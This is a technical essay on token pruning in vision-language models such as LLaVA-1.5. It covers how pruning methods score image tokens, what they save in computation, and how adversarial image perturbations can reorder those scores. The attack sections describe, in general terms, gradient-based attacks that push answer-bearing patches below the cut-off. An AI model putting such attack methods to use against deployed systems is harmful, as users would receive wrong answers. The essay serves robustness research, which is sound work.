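# Token pruning in transformers and its sensitivity to adversarial perturbations

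## How transformers score tokens and discard the low-ranked ones

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models and in vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. It processes its input as a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and an image token is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents one small square patch. Longer sequences take more computation, and images produce long sequences. Token pruning reduces this computation by scoring each token's importance while the model is running and discarding the lowest-ranked tokens, so that later layers have fewer to process.

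The model's answer depends on which tokens rank high enough to be kept. If an attacker can push important tokens down the ranking by slightly altering an image, the model has to answer without the part of the picture it needed. Most research on this dates from 2026, and the results conflict. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret the earlier evidence as showing that compression can either increase or reduce a model's robustness. The results are also hard to compare without some understanding of how the pruning methods work, because they get their scores from quite different parts of the model.

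### Attention and what it costs

Each layer of a transformer multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. The layer divides these products by the square root of the key length, d_k, and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The result is the attention weight from token i to token j:

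a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d_k ]

The attention output for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight a(i, j). This weight is token j's share in the update of token i, and most pruning methods reuse it as an importance score. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads, and a pruning method usually averages or sums the weights across them. In a language model, attention is also causal, so each token's update uses only that token and the ones before it.

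Each token needs a weight for every other token, so n tokens need about n² weights. LLaVA-1.5, the open model that most pruning papers test on, divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into a 24 by 24 grid and passes 576 image tokens to its language model. *VisionZip* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accompanying text ranges from a few dozen tokens to just over a hundred. The image tokens alone need 331,776 weights per head. Cutting them to 64 tokens, a ninth as many, reduces the weights to 4,096, which is 1/81 of the original number.

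The total bill falls by much less than that. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the floating-point operations (FLOPs) in one layer as

4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm

where d is the length of a token's vector and m is the width of the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. Only the middle term contains n². In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, d is 4,096 and m is 11,008, so 576 tokens cost about 93.3 billion operations per layer, of which the squared term makes up only 2.7 billion. With 64 tokens the cost is 10.1 billion. That is a saving by a factor of 9.2, barely more than the cut in tokens. The squared term overtakes the other two only above 2d + m tokens, here 19,200. Long videos do get into that region: Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, mention a model that encodes 128 frames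 into over 18,000 tokens. For a single image, though, pruning pays mainly because every part of every later layer has fewer tokens to work on, and the famous quadratic cost of attention has little to do with it.

### Three choices and one rule

Zhang and colleagues describe a pruning method by three choices: the layers at which it prunes, the function that scores the tokens, and the retention rate, which is the share of tokens it keeps at each of those layers. Once the tokens are scored, methods nearly always select them by the top-k rule. With n image tokens and a retention rate r, the method keeps the ⌈rn⌉ highest-scoring image tokens (rn rounded up) in their original order and drops the rest. It keeps all the text tokens.

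Many methods take the score from the text, on the reasoning that a question about a bus needs the patches that show the bus. If R is a set of reference text tokens, the text-guided score of image token j is the mean attention it receives from them:

s(j) = (1 / |R|) × Σ a(i, j), summed over the tokens i in R

R may be the whole question, a selection of its words, or only its last token. Other methods ignore the question and score image tokens using only the image. *SparseVILA* (2025) divides methods on this basis into query-aware and query-agnostic.

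Token pruning is older than vision-language models. Funnel-Transformer (2020) and Pyramid-BERT (2022) shortened the sequence inside BERT-style text models, and EViT and SPViT did the same in vision transformers, which mostly classify images. Text-only language models use related attention scores to evict entries from the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens.

### Scores from the image encoder

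Before an image reaches the language model, a separate transformer, the image encoder, turns its patches into tokens. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, adds one extra token that corresponds to no patch. This is the class token, and its job is to gather information about the image as a whole. Its attention to each patch therefore offers a ready-made importance score:

s(j) = softmax over j of [ q(class) · k(j) / √d_k ]

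VisionZip, by Yang and colleagues, scores each image token by the attention it receives from the class token, summed across heads, and keeps the top k as "dominant" tokens. It takes these scores from the encoder's second-to-last layer, which also supplies LLaVA's image tokens. For encoders without a class token, such as SigLIP, the score is the average attention a token receives from all the others. These scores are very uneven. In *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that the top 20% of tokens in CLIP received about 80% of the class token's attention.

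VisionZip then merges the leftover tokens instead of deleting them and the information they contain, as pure pruning would. Merging combines several tokens into one, usually by averaging. VisionZip picks evenly spaced targets among the leftover tokens, assigns each remaining one to the target with the most similar key, and averages each group into one "contextual" token. The language model receives these contextual tokens along with the top-ranked ones, so a low-ranked patch still has some influence on the answer, though it is diluted. ToMe, an earlier method for vision transformers, uses only merging, combining pairs of similar tokens in each layer. Papers on robustness often group pruning and merging together as token compression, but an attack that works against pure pruning may not work equally well against a method that merges.

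The class-token score favours objects in the foreground, so pruning by it can lead to wrong answers about the background. Zhang and colleagues designed VisPruner to address this weakness. VisPruner fills part of its token budget with the tokens that have the highest class-token attention. From the remainder, it repeatedly removes the tokens most similar to others (by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors) until those left fit the rest of the budget. They tested the two parts separately on LLaVA-1.5 with 64 tokens. Choosing by attention improved on random choice by 5% on TextVQA, a test about writing in pictures, and by 1.5% on POPE, which asks whether a given object is present. Adding the dissimilar tokens brought another 2.3% on TextVQA and 3.6% on POPE, a larger gain on POPE than attention gave.

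### Scores from the text, at one layer or several

Chen and colleagues started the line of work that prunes tokens inside the language model with their method FastV. They had measured how LLaVA-1.5 distributes its attention while it generates an answer. In the first two of its 32 layers, an image token received on average 50% as much attention as a token of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input). In the later layers, it received only 0.21% as much. They attribute the drop to the early layers collecting the important image information into a few "anchor" tokens elsewhere in the sequence, after which the image tokens are mostly unused.

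FastV runs the model normally up to layer K, ranks the image tokens there, and removes the lowest R% from all later layers. Chen and colleagues describe its score as the average attention a token receives from all other tokens, while Zhang and colleagues, who follow FastV in their own analysis, use only the attention from the last text token. With K = 2 and R = 50%, FastV cut FLOPs by about 45%, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 averaged 69.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 69.8 with all its tokens.

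Chen and colleagues also tried dropping half the image tokens at random, and the model did almost as well, scoring 99.5 on the captioning benchmark Nocaps against 100.1 with attention ranking. With so many tokens kept, the experiment mostly shows that image tokens are redundant, and shows much less about whether the score picks the right ones.

FastV makes a single decision, early, and a token that it discards at layer 2 cannot come back. Xing, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PyramidDrop*, tested how much the timing matters by removing tokens from LLaVA-1.5 at layer 2, 8, 16 or 24 and scoring it on TextVQA. At layer 2 every cut hurt. At layer 16 the model could lose 90% of its image tokens without an obvious decline, and at layer 24 the image tokens hardly mattered any more. PyramidDrop accordingly splits the model into stages and prunes at the end of each one except the last. Its score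 is the dot product of the last instruction token's query with each image token's key,

s(j) = q(last) · k(j)

which leaves out the softmax, a step that would not change the order within a head anyway. If a share λ of the tokens survives each cut, stage s works with λ^(s−1) of the original number. With four stages and λ = 0.5 the counts for LLaVA-1.5 are 576, 288, 144 and 72. The average is 270, or 47% of the original, which is where the theoretical saving of about 53% comes from.

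*SparseVLM* (2024) also prunes in several steps, but changes which tokens are used for scoring. In "What is the colour of the bus?", words like "the" and "of" have little to do with the picture, so their attention adds noise to the average. SparseVLM first selects the text tokens most related to the image, which *RTPrune* (2026) describes as "raters", and then ranks the image tokens by the attention from those raters alone. In the formula above, this means choosing R separately for each question and image.

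In *Less Is More*, Zhang and colleagues consider text guidance more effective because it can adapt to the question. The VisPruner experiments suggest otherwise. In LLaVA, the text comes after the image and the model's position encoding weakens attention over distance, so text tokens favour the nearest image tokens, which come from the bottom of the picture. Even after the researchers removed this bias, pruning by the last text token's attention did worse than random pruning on some benchmarks, because the attention was spread too evenly to single out the useful tokens. *When Text Matters* (2026) combines the two approaches by pruning with the encoder's attention early on, then with text attention around the middle of the language model. The most sensible reading of the dispute seems to be that text attention is a poor guide in the first few layers, where pruning would save the most computation,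 and a better one later, which fits what PyramidDrop showed about depth.

### Selection for diversity

Two patches of the same blue sky tend to get similar scores, so a top-k rule either keeps both or loses both. *DivPrune* (2025) drops the importance score altogether and treats pruning as a max-min diversity problem. Among all sets S of k tokens, it looks for the one whose two closest members are as far apart as possible:

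maximise, over sets S of size k, the smallest distance between any two tokens in S

Whether a token survives now depends on which others survive, so an attacker has no single ranked list to reorder. However, the method ignores the instruction, so it may keep a patch of carpet because nothing else looks like it. CDPruner, which *Beyond Attention or Similarity* introduced and *RTPrune* also describes, tries to fix this by computing similarity between tokens conditional on the instruction. It then selects tokens with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of unlike items.

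### Budgets that vary with the input

Most of these methods keep the same number of tokens for a blank wall as for a page of newsprint. Shang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-PruMerge*, let the image decide. PruMerge uses the same class-token score as VisionZip but replaces the top-k rule with a test for outliers. Let Q1 and Q3 be the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the scores. The method keeps token j if

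s(j) > Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

PruMerge keeps few tokens for an image with a few strongly attended patches and more for a screen full of text. On LLaVA-1.5, it keeps an average of about 32 of an image's tokens, or 5.5%. It then merges each kept token with the tokens whose keys are most similar, using an average weighted by class-token attention. A variant, PruMerge+, also keeps evenly spaced samples from the rest of the image, which brings the total to roughly a quarter of the tokens. The vision transformers ATS, A-ViT and AdaViT also adjust their computation to each image.

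### What pruning saves and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues provide the most convenient comparison of clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs). It covers ten benchmarks on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and gives the share of full-token performance that the model retains at each token budget.

| Method | Source of the score | 128 tokens | 64 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMe | similarity (merging only) | 83.9% | 73.9% | 61.4% |
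| FastV | text | 85.4% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| SparseVLM | text | 94.4% | 86.4% | 77.9% |
| PruMerge+ | class token | 95.8% | 90.6% | 83.0% |
| VisionZip | class token | 98.4% | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| VisPruner | class token and diversity | 99.6% | 96.6% | 91.5% |

This table comes from the VisPruner paper, so VisPruner's place at the top deserves a little suspicion. FastV's scores at 64 tokens, such as 46.1 on the visual-reasoning benchmark GQA and 47.8 on TextVQA, also appear unchanged in the VisionZip and PyramidDrop papers, which suggests that the teams copied a common set of results and did not each rerun FastV. *VLM-Pruner* (2025) reports 98.07% at 128 tokens and 95.61% at 64 on the same model, about level with the older VisionZip, though its average may not cover the same benchmarks.

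Average scores also hide differences between benchmarks. When FastV removed 90% of the image tokens after layer 2, the score on Nocaps fell from 99.8 to 72.1, while the score on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions, went from 34.8 to 35. Presumably MMMU measures little of what pruning removes. *AdaptInfer* (2025) reports that SparseVLM keeps 102.1% of the original performance with half the tokens, 96.4% with 30% and only 68.6% with 10%. On POPE alone, its score drops from 86.4 with half the tokens to 40.3 with 10%. Performance falls sharply only when few tokens remain, which matters for research on attacks because a model at 10% retention is already fragile on unperturbed images.

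In the conference version of SparseVLM, Zhang et al. (2025) report that it saved 54% of FLOPs on LLaVA but only 37% of GPU time, while keeping 97% of the accuracy. VisPruner shows a similar gap on LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA-1.5 that takes up to 2,880 image tokens. Keeping 160 tokens cut FLOPs by 91% and running time by 75%, from 313 to 78 milliseconds, and the model kept 86.7% of its accuracy. With the same number of tokens, FastV took 112 milliseconds and saved almost no memory. It needs the full table of attention weights inside the language model, so it can't use FlashAttention, a faster implementation that never stores that table.

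The savings also vary by stage. A model first processes the entire input in one pass (the prefill), then writes its reply one token at a time (decoding). *CoreMatching* (2025) points out that pruning speeds up decoding far less than the prefill. Timings in *LoopZip* (2026), a study of models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, are consistent with this. When VisionZip removed half the image tokens, what appears to be the prefill time fell by 42% and the decoding time by 11%.

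### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an image x so that the model gets x + δ wrong. To keep the change small, researchers set a limit, epsilon (ε), on how far any single pixel value may move:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol on the left stands for the largest change anywhere in the image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 16/255 each colour value of each pixel can change by at most 16. The same limit applies to random noise and to changes computed by an attacker, but the two can have very different effects at the same ε.

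The standard way to compute such a change is projected gradient descent. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the attacker wants, and calculates its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker then moves each pixel a small step in that direction, brings any pixel that has gone beyond ε back to the limit (the projection), and repeats from the new image, often for dozens of rounds. Despite the name "descent", this method increases the loss. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how pruning complicates this process. A token is either in the top k or out of it, so the selection provides almost no gradient to follow. The scores behind the selection change smoothly, so attackers target them instead.

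Computing gradients requires access to the model, and attacks differ in how much access they assume. A white-box attacker has all of the target's parameters. The main attack in *Less Is More* is white-box and uses the language model, the user's question and the pruning settings. The attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues needs only the image encoder's parameters and treats the pruning method and the language model as unknown. They argue that this is realistic because developers often build on public encoders. Li and colleagues make the same assumption and also do not use the question. Their attacker knows the token budget's range but not its exact value. A transfer attack requires no access to the target's parameters, since the attacker computes the image on a different model and hopes that it also works on the target.

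## When a small change in scores alters which tokens are kept

Top-k pruning depends only on the order of the scores. Altering the image can change every score without changing which tokens are kept, as long as every kept token still scores higher than every dropped one. How much the scores must change to alter the kept set depends on the gap between the lowest kept score and the highest dropped score.

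### The margin at the cut-off

Write s[k] for the k-th largest score. The gap at the cut-off is

g = s[k] − s[k+1]

If a perturbation moves every score by less than half the gap g = s[k] − s[k+1], the retained set can't change. Kept tokens start at s[k] or higher, so they stay above the midpoint of the gap, s[k] − g/2, while dropped tokens start at s[k+1] or lower and stay below it.

If six tokens have scores of 0.30, 0.22, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.09 and the top three are kept, the gap between the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped is 0.14 − 0.13 = 0.01. The same tokens are kept as long as every score moves by less than 0.005. If the third score falls by 0.0051 to 0.1349 and the fourth rises by 0.0051 to 0.1351, the fourth token replaces the third. The top score could fall by 0.1 without affecting the selection. If only two tokens were kept, the gap would be 0.08 and the selection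 would tolerate shifts eight times as large, so a small change in retention rate can make the selection for the same image much more sensitive to perturbation.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If all six scores rose by 0.05, the same tokens would be kept, because only the differences between scores matter. But attention weights can't all rise together, because they sum to one. When one token's weight rises, the total weight of the others falls, so scores normally move in opposite directions.

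The condition is different for PruMerge because it compares scores with a threshold that depends on those scores. A perturbation can also change how many tokens PruMerge keeps.

### Why the gap is usually small

If the scores of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens sum to one, the average score is about 0.0017, but the gaps between neighbouring scores in the ranking are far smaller. The VisPruner paper found that the top 20% of tokens in CLIP receive about 80% of the class token's attention. Those 115 tokens have an average score of about 0.007. The other 461 scores must lie between zero and that average, so the average gap among them is at most about 0.000015. An individual gap may be larger, but developers set the number of tokens kept to fit a compute budget, so there is no reason for the cut-off to fall at a large gap.

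Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, measured how much noise changes the ranking of tokens. They used FasterVLM, which scores tokens by class-token attention averaged over heads. Mild Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) shifted the attention values by 0.0016 on average and replaced 87% of the top 15 tokens. The original top 15 moved by an average of 288 places, about what a random shuffle of all 576 tokens would produce. They attribute this to the scores being extremely close together. But a shift of 0.0016 is nearly as large as the average score, so the change in attention was not small.

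*How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) reports much steadier rankings. Under mild changes to the image, 70% of the top 64 tokens stayed in the top 64, compared with 11% expected by chance. For the top 448, 91% stayed, compared with 78% by chance. Both teams used LLaVA-1.5, and I doubt that the different token budgets and types of noise explain all of the disagreement.

 

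Zhang and colleagues, who added random noise of bounded size, also found that rank correlations fall as the noise grows.

### From scores back to queries and keys

PyramidDrop can leave out the softmax because, for one query and one head, all the weights share the same denominator and the exponential function preserves order. Token j outranks token l exactly when q · k(j) is larger than q · k(l). An attacker can therefore work on the query-key products alone.

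Zhang and colleagues use this shortcut in their attack. They describe importance scores as proportional to the products and add a term that raises them, alongside a loss that compares tokens in pairs. "Proportional" is too strong even for a single query, since a weight grows exponentially with its product. Once a method averages over several queries or heads, the products may not even give the right order. Here is a case with two heads and three tokens (the products are already divided by √d_k):

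| Token | Product, head 1 | Product, head 2 | Average product | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.368 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.158 |
| C | 5 | −5 | 0.0 | 0.474 |

B has a higher average product than A but less than half its average weight. In head 1, C receives 95% of the attention, so B's lead over A there adds little to B's average weight. If C's product in head 2 rises from −5 to 5, A's average weight drops to 0.012 and B's to 0.027, which reverses their order although none of their own products changed. With averaged scores, an attacker can therefore reorder two tokens by altering a third. Raising a token's products still raises its weight if the other products stay fixed, so the shortcut moves the weight in a useful direction but does not determine the token's final rank.

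### How much attention the dropped tokens held

The margin condition concerns which tokens survive. The effect of dropping the others on a layer's output is a separate calculation. For one query, let t be the total attention that the dropped tokens held. Without them, the softmax divides each surviving weight by 1 − t so that the weights sum to one again. Total variation, a standard distance between two distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences. The survivors gain t in total and the dropped tokens lose t, so the distance is

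½ (t + t) = t

Keeping the top three of the six tokens above gives t = 0.34, and their weights become 0.45, 0.33 and 0.21.

For the output, let μ_kept and μ_dropped be the attention-weighted averages of the value vectors in the two groups. The full output is (1 − t) μ_kept + t μ_dropped, and the pruned output is μ_kept. The difference is

t (μ_dropped − μ_kept)

If no value vector is longer than C, neither average is longer than C, and the error is at most 2tC.

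Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, prove both results and tighten the second. They replace 2C with the largest distance between a kept and a dropped value vector, so dropping near-duplicates costs little even if they held much of the attention. They also bound t using only the gap Δ between the k-th and the next scaled product:

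t ≤ 1 / (1 + (k / (n − k)) e^Δ)

Guaranteeing t ≤ 0.0001 when keeping 32 of 10,000 keys requires a gap Δ of about 15, which makes the 32nd-largest weight roughly three million times the 33rd. If 64 of 576 tokens are kept and there is almost no gap, the formula guarantees only that t is at most 0.89.

Swapping tokens that are nearly tied at the cut-off loses little of the original attention. If no score changes by more than η and m tokens are replaced, the new set's total original attention is at most 2mη lower than the old set's. In the six-token example, the swap lowers this total by 0.01. Serious harm requires either large score changes or a token whose score is too low for its effect on the model's output.

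The bound on the output compares full and pruned attention on the same input, so on an altered image it uses the altered scores. Suppose an attacker raises the attention on patches of sky until they hold 95% of it, and the patch with the answer is dropped. Then t is 0.05, and the bound is just as small as it would be for a correct selection on a clean image.

The bound on dropped attention also covers only one layer. The sparse attention that Tzachristas and colleagues analyse keeps every key and selects among them again for each query. Token pruning removes a token from all later layers, where other queries might have relied on it, so a small t at layer 2 does not bound the error at layer 20. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work for a theoretical guarantee that attention-based compression preserves the model's downstream outputs. The single-layer bound does not establish that guarantee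 without further assumptions about the later layers.

### A changed set and a wrong answer

Swapping one patch of blue sky for another changes which tokens are kept but should not change the answer. Rossigneux and colleagues attribute their own result to this kind of swap. They argue that accuracy hardly changed because neighbouring patches often carry nearly the same content, so similar tokens replaced the displaced ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when they kept fewer tokens or used much stronger noise, though strong noise also damages the content of the tokens that are kept.

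Song and colleagues provide better evidence of redundancy because they compared two selection rules on the same images, one based on class-token attention and the other on diversity conditional on the instruction. Each rule kept 128 tokens, and the two sets had roughly 60 to 70 in common, an intersection-over-union (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set) of 0.30 to 0.39. Accuracy was still close, at 52.8% and 52.6% on TextVQA and 58.5% and 59.8% on GQA. In another test, they deleted the 128 most attended tokens, which an attention-based pruner would keep, and left the other 448. Accuracy on GQA fell only from 61.9% to 58.5%.

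Versions of a method with similar average scores can still get different questions wrong. With 64 tokens on GQA, only the diversity version of the method was correct on 8.1% of the questions, and only the attention version was correct on 5.3%. Two runs of the attention version with different sets of altered images disagreed on only 2.4%. The choice of tokens therefore decided whether the answer was right for roughly one question in eight.

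A swap is most obviously harmful when the dropped token shows a small word on a sign. Each image token in LLaVA-1.5 covers 14 by 14 pixels, so the word may occupy only one or two patches. The encoder's attention spreads some information between patches, but pure pruning may still leave the word illegible. The margin at the cut-off does not indicate whether the token at risk shows that word or a piece of sky.

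Random changes may mostly displace tokens that matter little to accuracy. Song and colleagues measured how much each token's score varied across mildly altered copies of an image, relative to that token's mean score. Removing tokens with unstable scores reduced accuracy less than removing tokens with stable scores and similar average attention. The average variation they report is below 0.3%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of marked shifts in attention. In any case, an attacker chooses which tokens to displace and is not limited to those with unstable scores.

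### Fragile and certified rankings in earlier work

Researchers found the same problem years earlier in saliency maps, which score each pixel by its importance to a classifier's decision. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for changes to an image that rearrange these scores without changing the predicted label. They tested three scoring methods on 512 ImageNet photographs. After each pixel's value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, less than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes designed to lower the top pixels' scores were far more effective.

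Their explanation is that tiny changes add up over many inputs. Take a model whose output is g(w · x), where x is the input, w a list of weights and g a curved function. A change δ alters each gradient-based importance score, relative to its size, by about

(w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of fixed length, that sum can grow with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Query-key products are also sums over many coordinates, so a similar build-up is plausible in token pruning, though the linear model doesn't prove it. A scrambled saliency map misleads the person reading it, but a scrambled token ranking is more serious because it changes which tokens the model processes.

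Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, responded with a certificate, a proven minimum for how many of the top K pixels stay in the top K under any perturbation up to a given size. They average the saliency map over many noisy copies of the image. Let h[i] be the i-th largest averaged score (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), σ the strength of the noise, ρ the largest allowed perturbation measured by Euclidean length, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. At least i of the top K pixels stay if

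Φ(Φ⁻¹(h[i]) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h[2K − i]

To certify that 80 of the top 100 tokens stay, one compares the 80th score with the 120th, which avoids the closely spaced scores around the cut-off. In the six-token example above, all three kept tokens are guaranteed to stay if scores shift by less than 0.005, and at least two of them if scores shift by less than 0.05.

The certificate was too weak to be useful for ordinary averaged maps. It became useful when Levine and colleagues set the top-ranked pixels in each noisy copy to one and the rest to zero before averaging, so that the average showed how often each pixel ranked at the top. Even then, the bounds they plot for ImageNet use ρ = 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel value by 16/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 24, some 800 times as large. They also found that training a classifier to resist attacks on its labels made its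 saliency rankings only slightly more stable. The overlap under attack was 58.5% with this training and 57.3% without it.

Later papers, including *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) and *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023), extended such certificates to other importance maps. The closest to token pruning is *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023), which adds noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and certifies the overlap of the top attention scores. A reproduction, *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), argues that the original proof calculates the smallest change that preserves the overlap, when the guarantee should rest on the smallest change that breaks it.

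No pruning method appears to have a comparable certificate yet. *FlashVLM* (2025) proves a different stability property. If every image token lies within distance δ of some kept token, and the measured distances shift by at most ε, every token still lies within δ + ε of a kept one. The result applies only when the set of kept tokens is fixed, but an attack changes which tokens the method keeps.

The amount of computation is one likely obstacle. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 noisy copies per image. On LLaVA-NeXT, Song and colleagues reported that one extra pass through the image encoder takes 2.56 trillion operations, compared with 42.64 trillion for the whole unpruned model and 5.02 trillion with ordinary pruning to 320 tokens. About 15 extra passes would cancel the savings from pruning.

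## Experiments that add noise or swap the retained tokens

No certificate covers token pruning, so researchers have to measure by experiment how much a disturbed ranking harms a model. Some have added random noise to images and compared pruned with unpruned models. Others have taken images on which a pruned model failed and swapped some of the tokens it kept.

### Random noise with and without pruning

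Zhang and colleagues, in *Less Is More*, added Gaussian noise to the images in POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether an object is present. They capped the change to any pixel value at 16/255 in one run and 32/255 in another. They tested LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL (an open model from Alibaba), pruning tokens at the second layer of the language model, as in FastV. Retention rates ranged from 1.0 (no pruning) to 0.1. At each rate, they calculated a robustness gap, the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on noisy ones. The gap was wider with pruning than without it for both models and both noise levels, and it grew as the retention rate fell.

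Later in the paper they give exact scores at a retention rate of 0.2. Noise lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 97.8% to 95.5% with all its tokens, and from 88.4% to 79.1% with FastV. To four decimal places, these scores all match fractions with a denominator of 311, so the test apparently had only 311 questions. If so, noise reduced the number of correct answers by 7 for the unpruned model and by 29 for the pruned model. Pruning alone had already reduced it by 29 on clean images.

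Zhang and colleagues removed every question that the model answered the same way without seeing the image. The filter makes sense in a study of vision, but damage to the image probably lowers performance more on the remaining questions than it would on the full benchmark.

POPE with FastV is also one of the worst cases. The table shows by how many percentage points noise lowered LLaVA's scores on three benchmarks, including MME, which tests perception and reasoning.

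| Benchmark | All tokens | FastV | PyramidDrop | SparseVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| TextVQA | 13.4 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| MME | 2.3 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

On TextVQA, the unpruned model lost more accuracy than any pruned version. SparseVLM lost less accuracy than the unpruned model on all three benchmarks, although its accuracy on clean POPE images was only 67.9%, which left less room for a drop.

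Including LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, the experiments cover 27 combinations of model, benchmark and pruning method. The pruned model lost more points than the unpruned one in 13 of them and fewer in 14. Zhang and colleagues prefer a relative measure, the compression sensitivity gap, which is the share of its clean accuracy the unpruned model keeps minus the share the pruned model keeps of its own. For random noise, the gap averages 2.36%, but it is below 1% in 18 of the 27 combinations, and the median is 0.3%, or about one question in 311.

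Even that average may be too high. The largest value, 10.8% for Qwen2.5-VL on POPE, appears under both SparseVLM and PyramidDrop, but the accuracies in the SparseVLM row give 18.4%. At least one of these entries is probably a copying error. Without the two 10.8% values, the average is 1.7%.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that robust models become "highly vulnerable" once compression is on. The noise limit of 32/255 is eight times the 4/255 that some designed attacks use. If noise that strong causes so little extra loss in most pruned models, ordinary camera noise is unlikely to be a special hazard for them. But the extra loss on POPE with FastV is too large to dismiss, and Zhang and colleagues used POPE to look for its cause.

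### How far the ranking moves

They compared the token ranking of each clean image with that of its noisy copy, using four measures. Kendall's τ checks every pair of tokens and counts whether the two rankings agree on which token is higher:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Spearman's ρ depends on d, the number of places each of the n tokens has moved:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

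τ and ρ both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and are close to 0 for unrelated rankings. If the third and fourth of six tokens swap places, τ is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87 and ρ is 0.94, the same values as if the top two had swapped. But if a method keeps the top three tokens, only swapping the third and fourth changes which tokens it keeps. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026), a study of pruning inside the language model, also warns that a high overall correlation does not guarantee that the same tokens make the cut-off.

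The other two measures cover changes in the top 100 tokens. Top-100 preservation is the share of the clean image's top 100 tokens that remain in the top 100 after noise is added. Bottom-100 infiltration is the share of the clean image's lowest 100 tokens that move into the top 100. With LLaVA's 576 tokens, a random shuffle would give about 17% for both.

For both models, τ, ρ and Top-100 preservation fell and Bottom-100 infiltration rose as the noise grew. A token has to climb at least 377 places to count as infiltration, but a slight rise in its score may be enough when scores are as closely spaced as Rossigneux and colleagues found.

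Noise also affects some parts of a picture more than others. Song and colleagues changed the colour of the padding around images, added mild noise and rescaled the images. Attention to tokens on players, a ball and banners stayed steady, while attention to tokens from less informative regions fluctuated and sometimes briefly ranked high. At tight token budgets, the model did better when the tokens with the most variable attention were pruned than when those with the least attention were. This supports the idea that random noise mostly displaces tokens the model doesn't need.

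### Pruning the noisy image with the clean ranking

Noise can hurt a pruned model in two ways. It can make the pruning method drop the wrong tokens, or it can damage the content of the tokens that survive. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by running the pruned model in three configurations:

- a clean image, pruned by its own ranking
- a noisy image, pruned by its own ranking
- a noisy image, pruned by the ranking of the clean image

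In the last configuration, the model receives noisy tokens from the positions it would have kept without noise. Accuracy returned almost to the level of the clean image, even with noise of up to 64/255. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the unstable ranking causes most of the accuracy loss, and that the noise leaves the content of the tokens largely intact.

This control is the best evidence in the paper for that explanation, because the two runs on noisy images differ only in which tokens survive. It doesn't require knowing the right answer or single out questions that the model got wrong. However, the result covers only random noise. An attacker can damage the surviving tokens as well as reorder them, and CAA, the attack that Zhang and colleagues later designed, does both. The control also isn't a defence, because a deployed system has only the noisy image from which to rank tokens.

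The missing combination is a clean image pruned with a noisy ranking. If the changed ranking alone causes the loss of accuracy, accuracy there should fall about as far as it does on the noisy image. *Pruning All-Rounder* (2024) reports a similar experiment, which left the images unchanged and added Gaussian noise to FastV's ranking, with five random seeds and retention rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. FastV's own ranking beat random selection by a large margin, but some of the noisy rankings did better still. The best of five random draws will often look good by luck, so this result doesn't provide a better pruning method. But it means a changed ranking isn't necessarily worse, so a fall in τ or ρ can't be used as a measure of lost accuracy.

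Zhang and colleagues also kept the lowest-ranked tokens instead of the highest. Performance collapsed, so the scores at layer 2 do carry information about which tokens the model needs. The test is less relevant to noise, because noise scrambles a ranking rather than reversing it. A thoroughly scrambled ranking is closer to random selection, and the FastV paper reports that removing half of LLaVA's image tokens at random did little harm.

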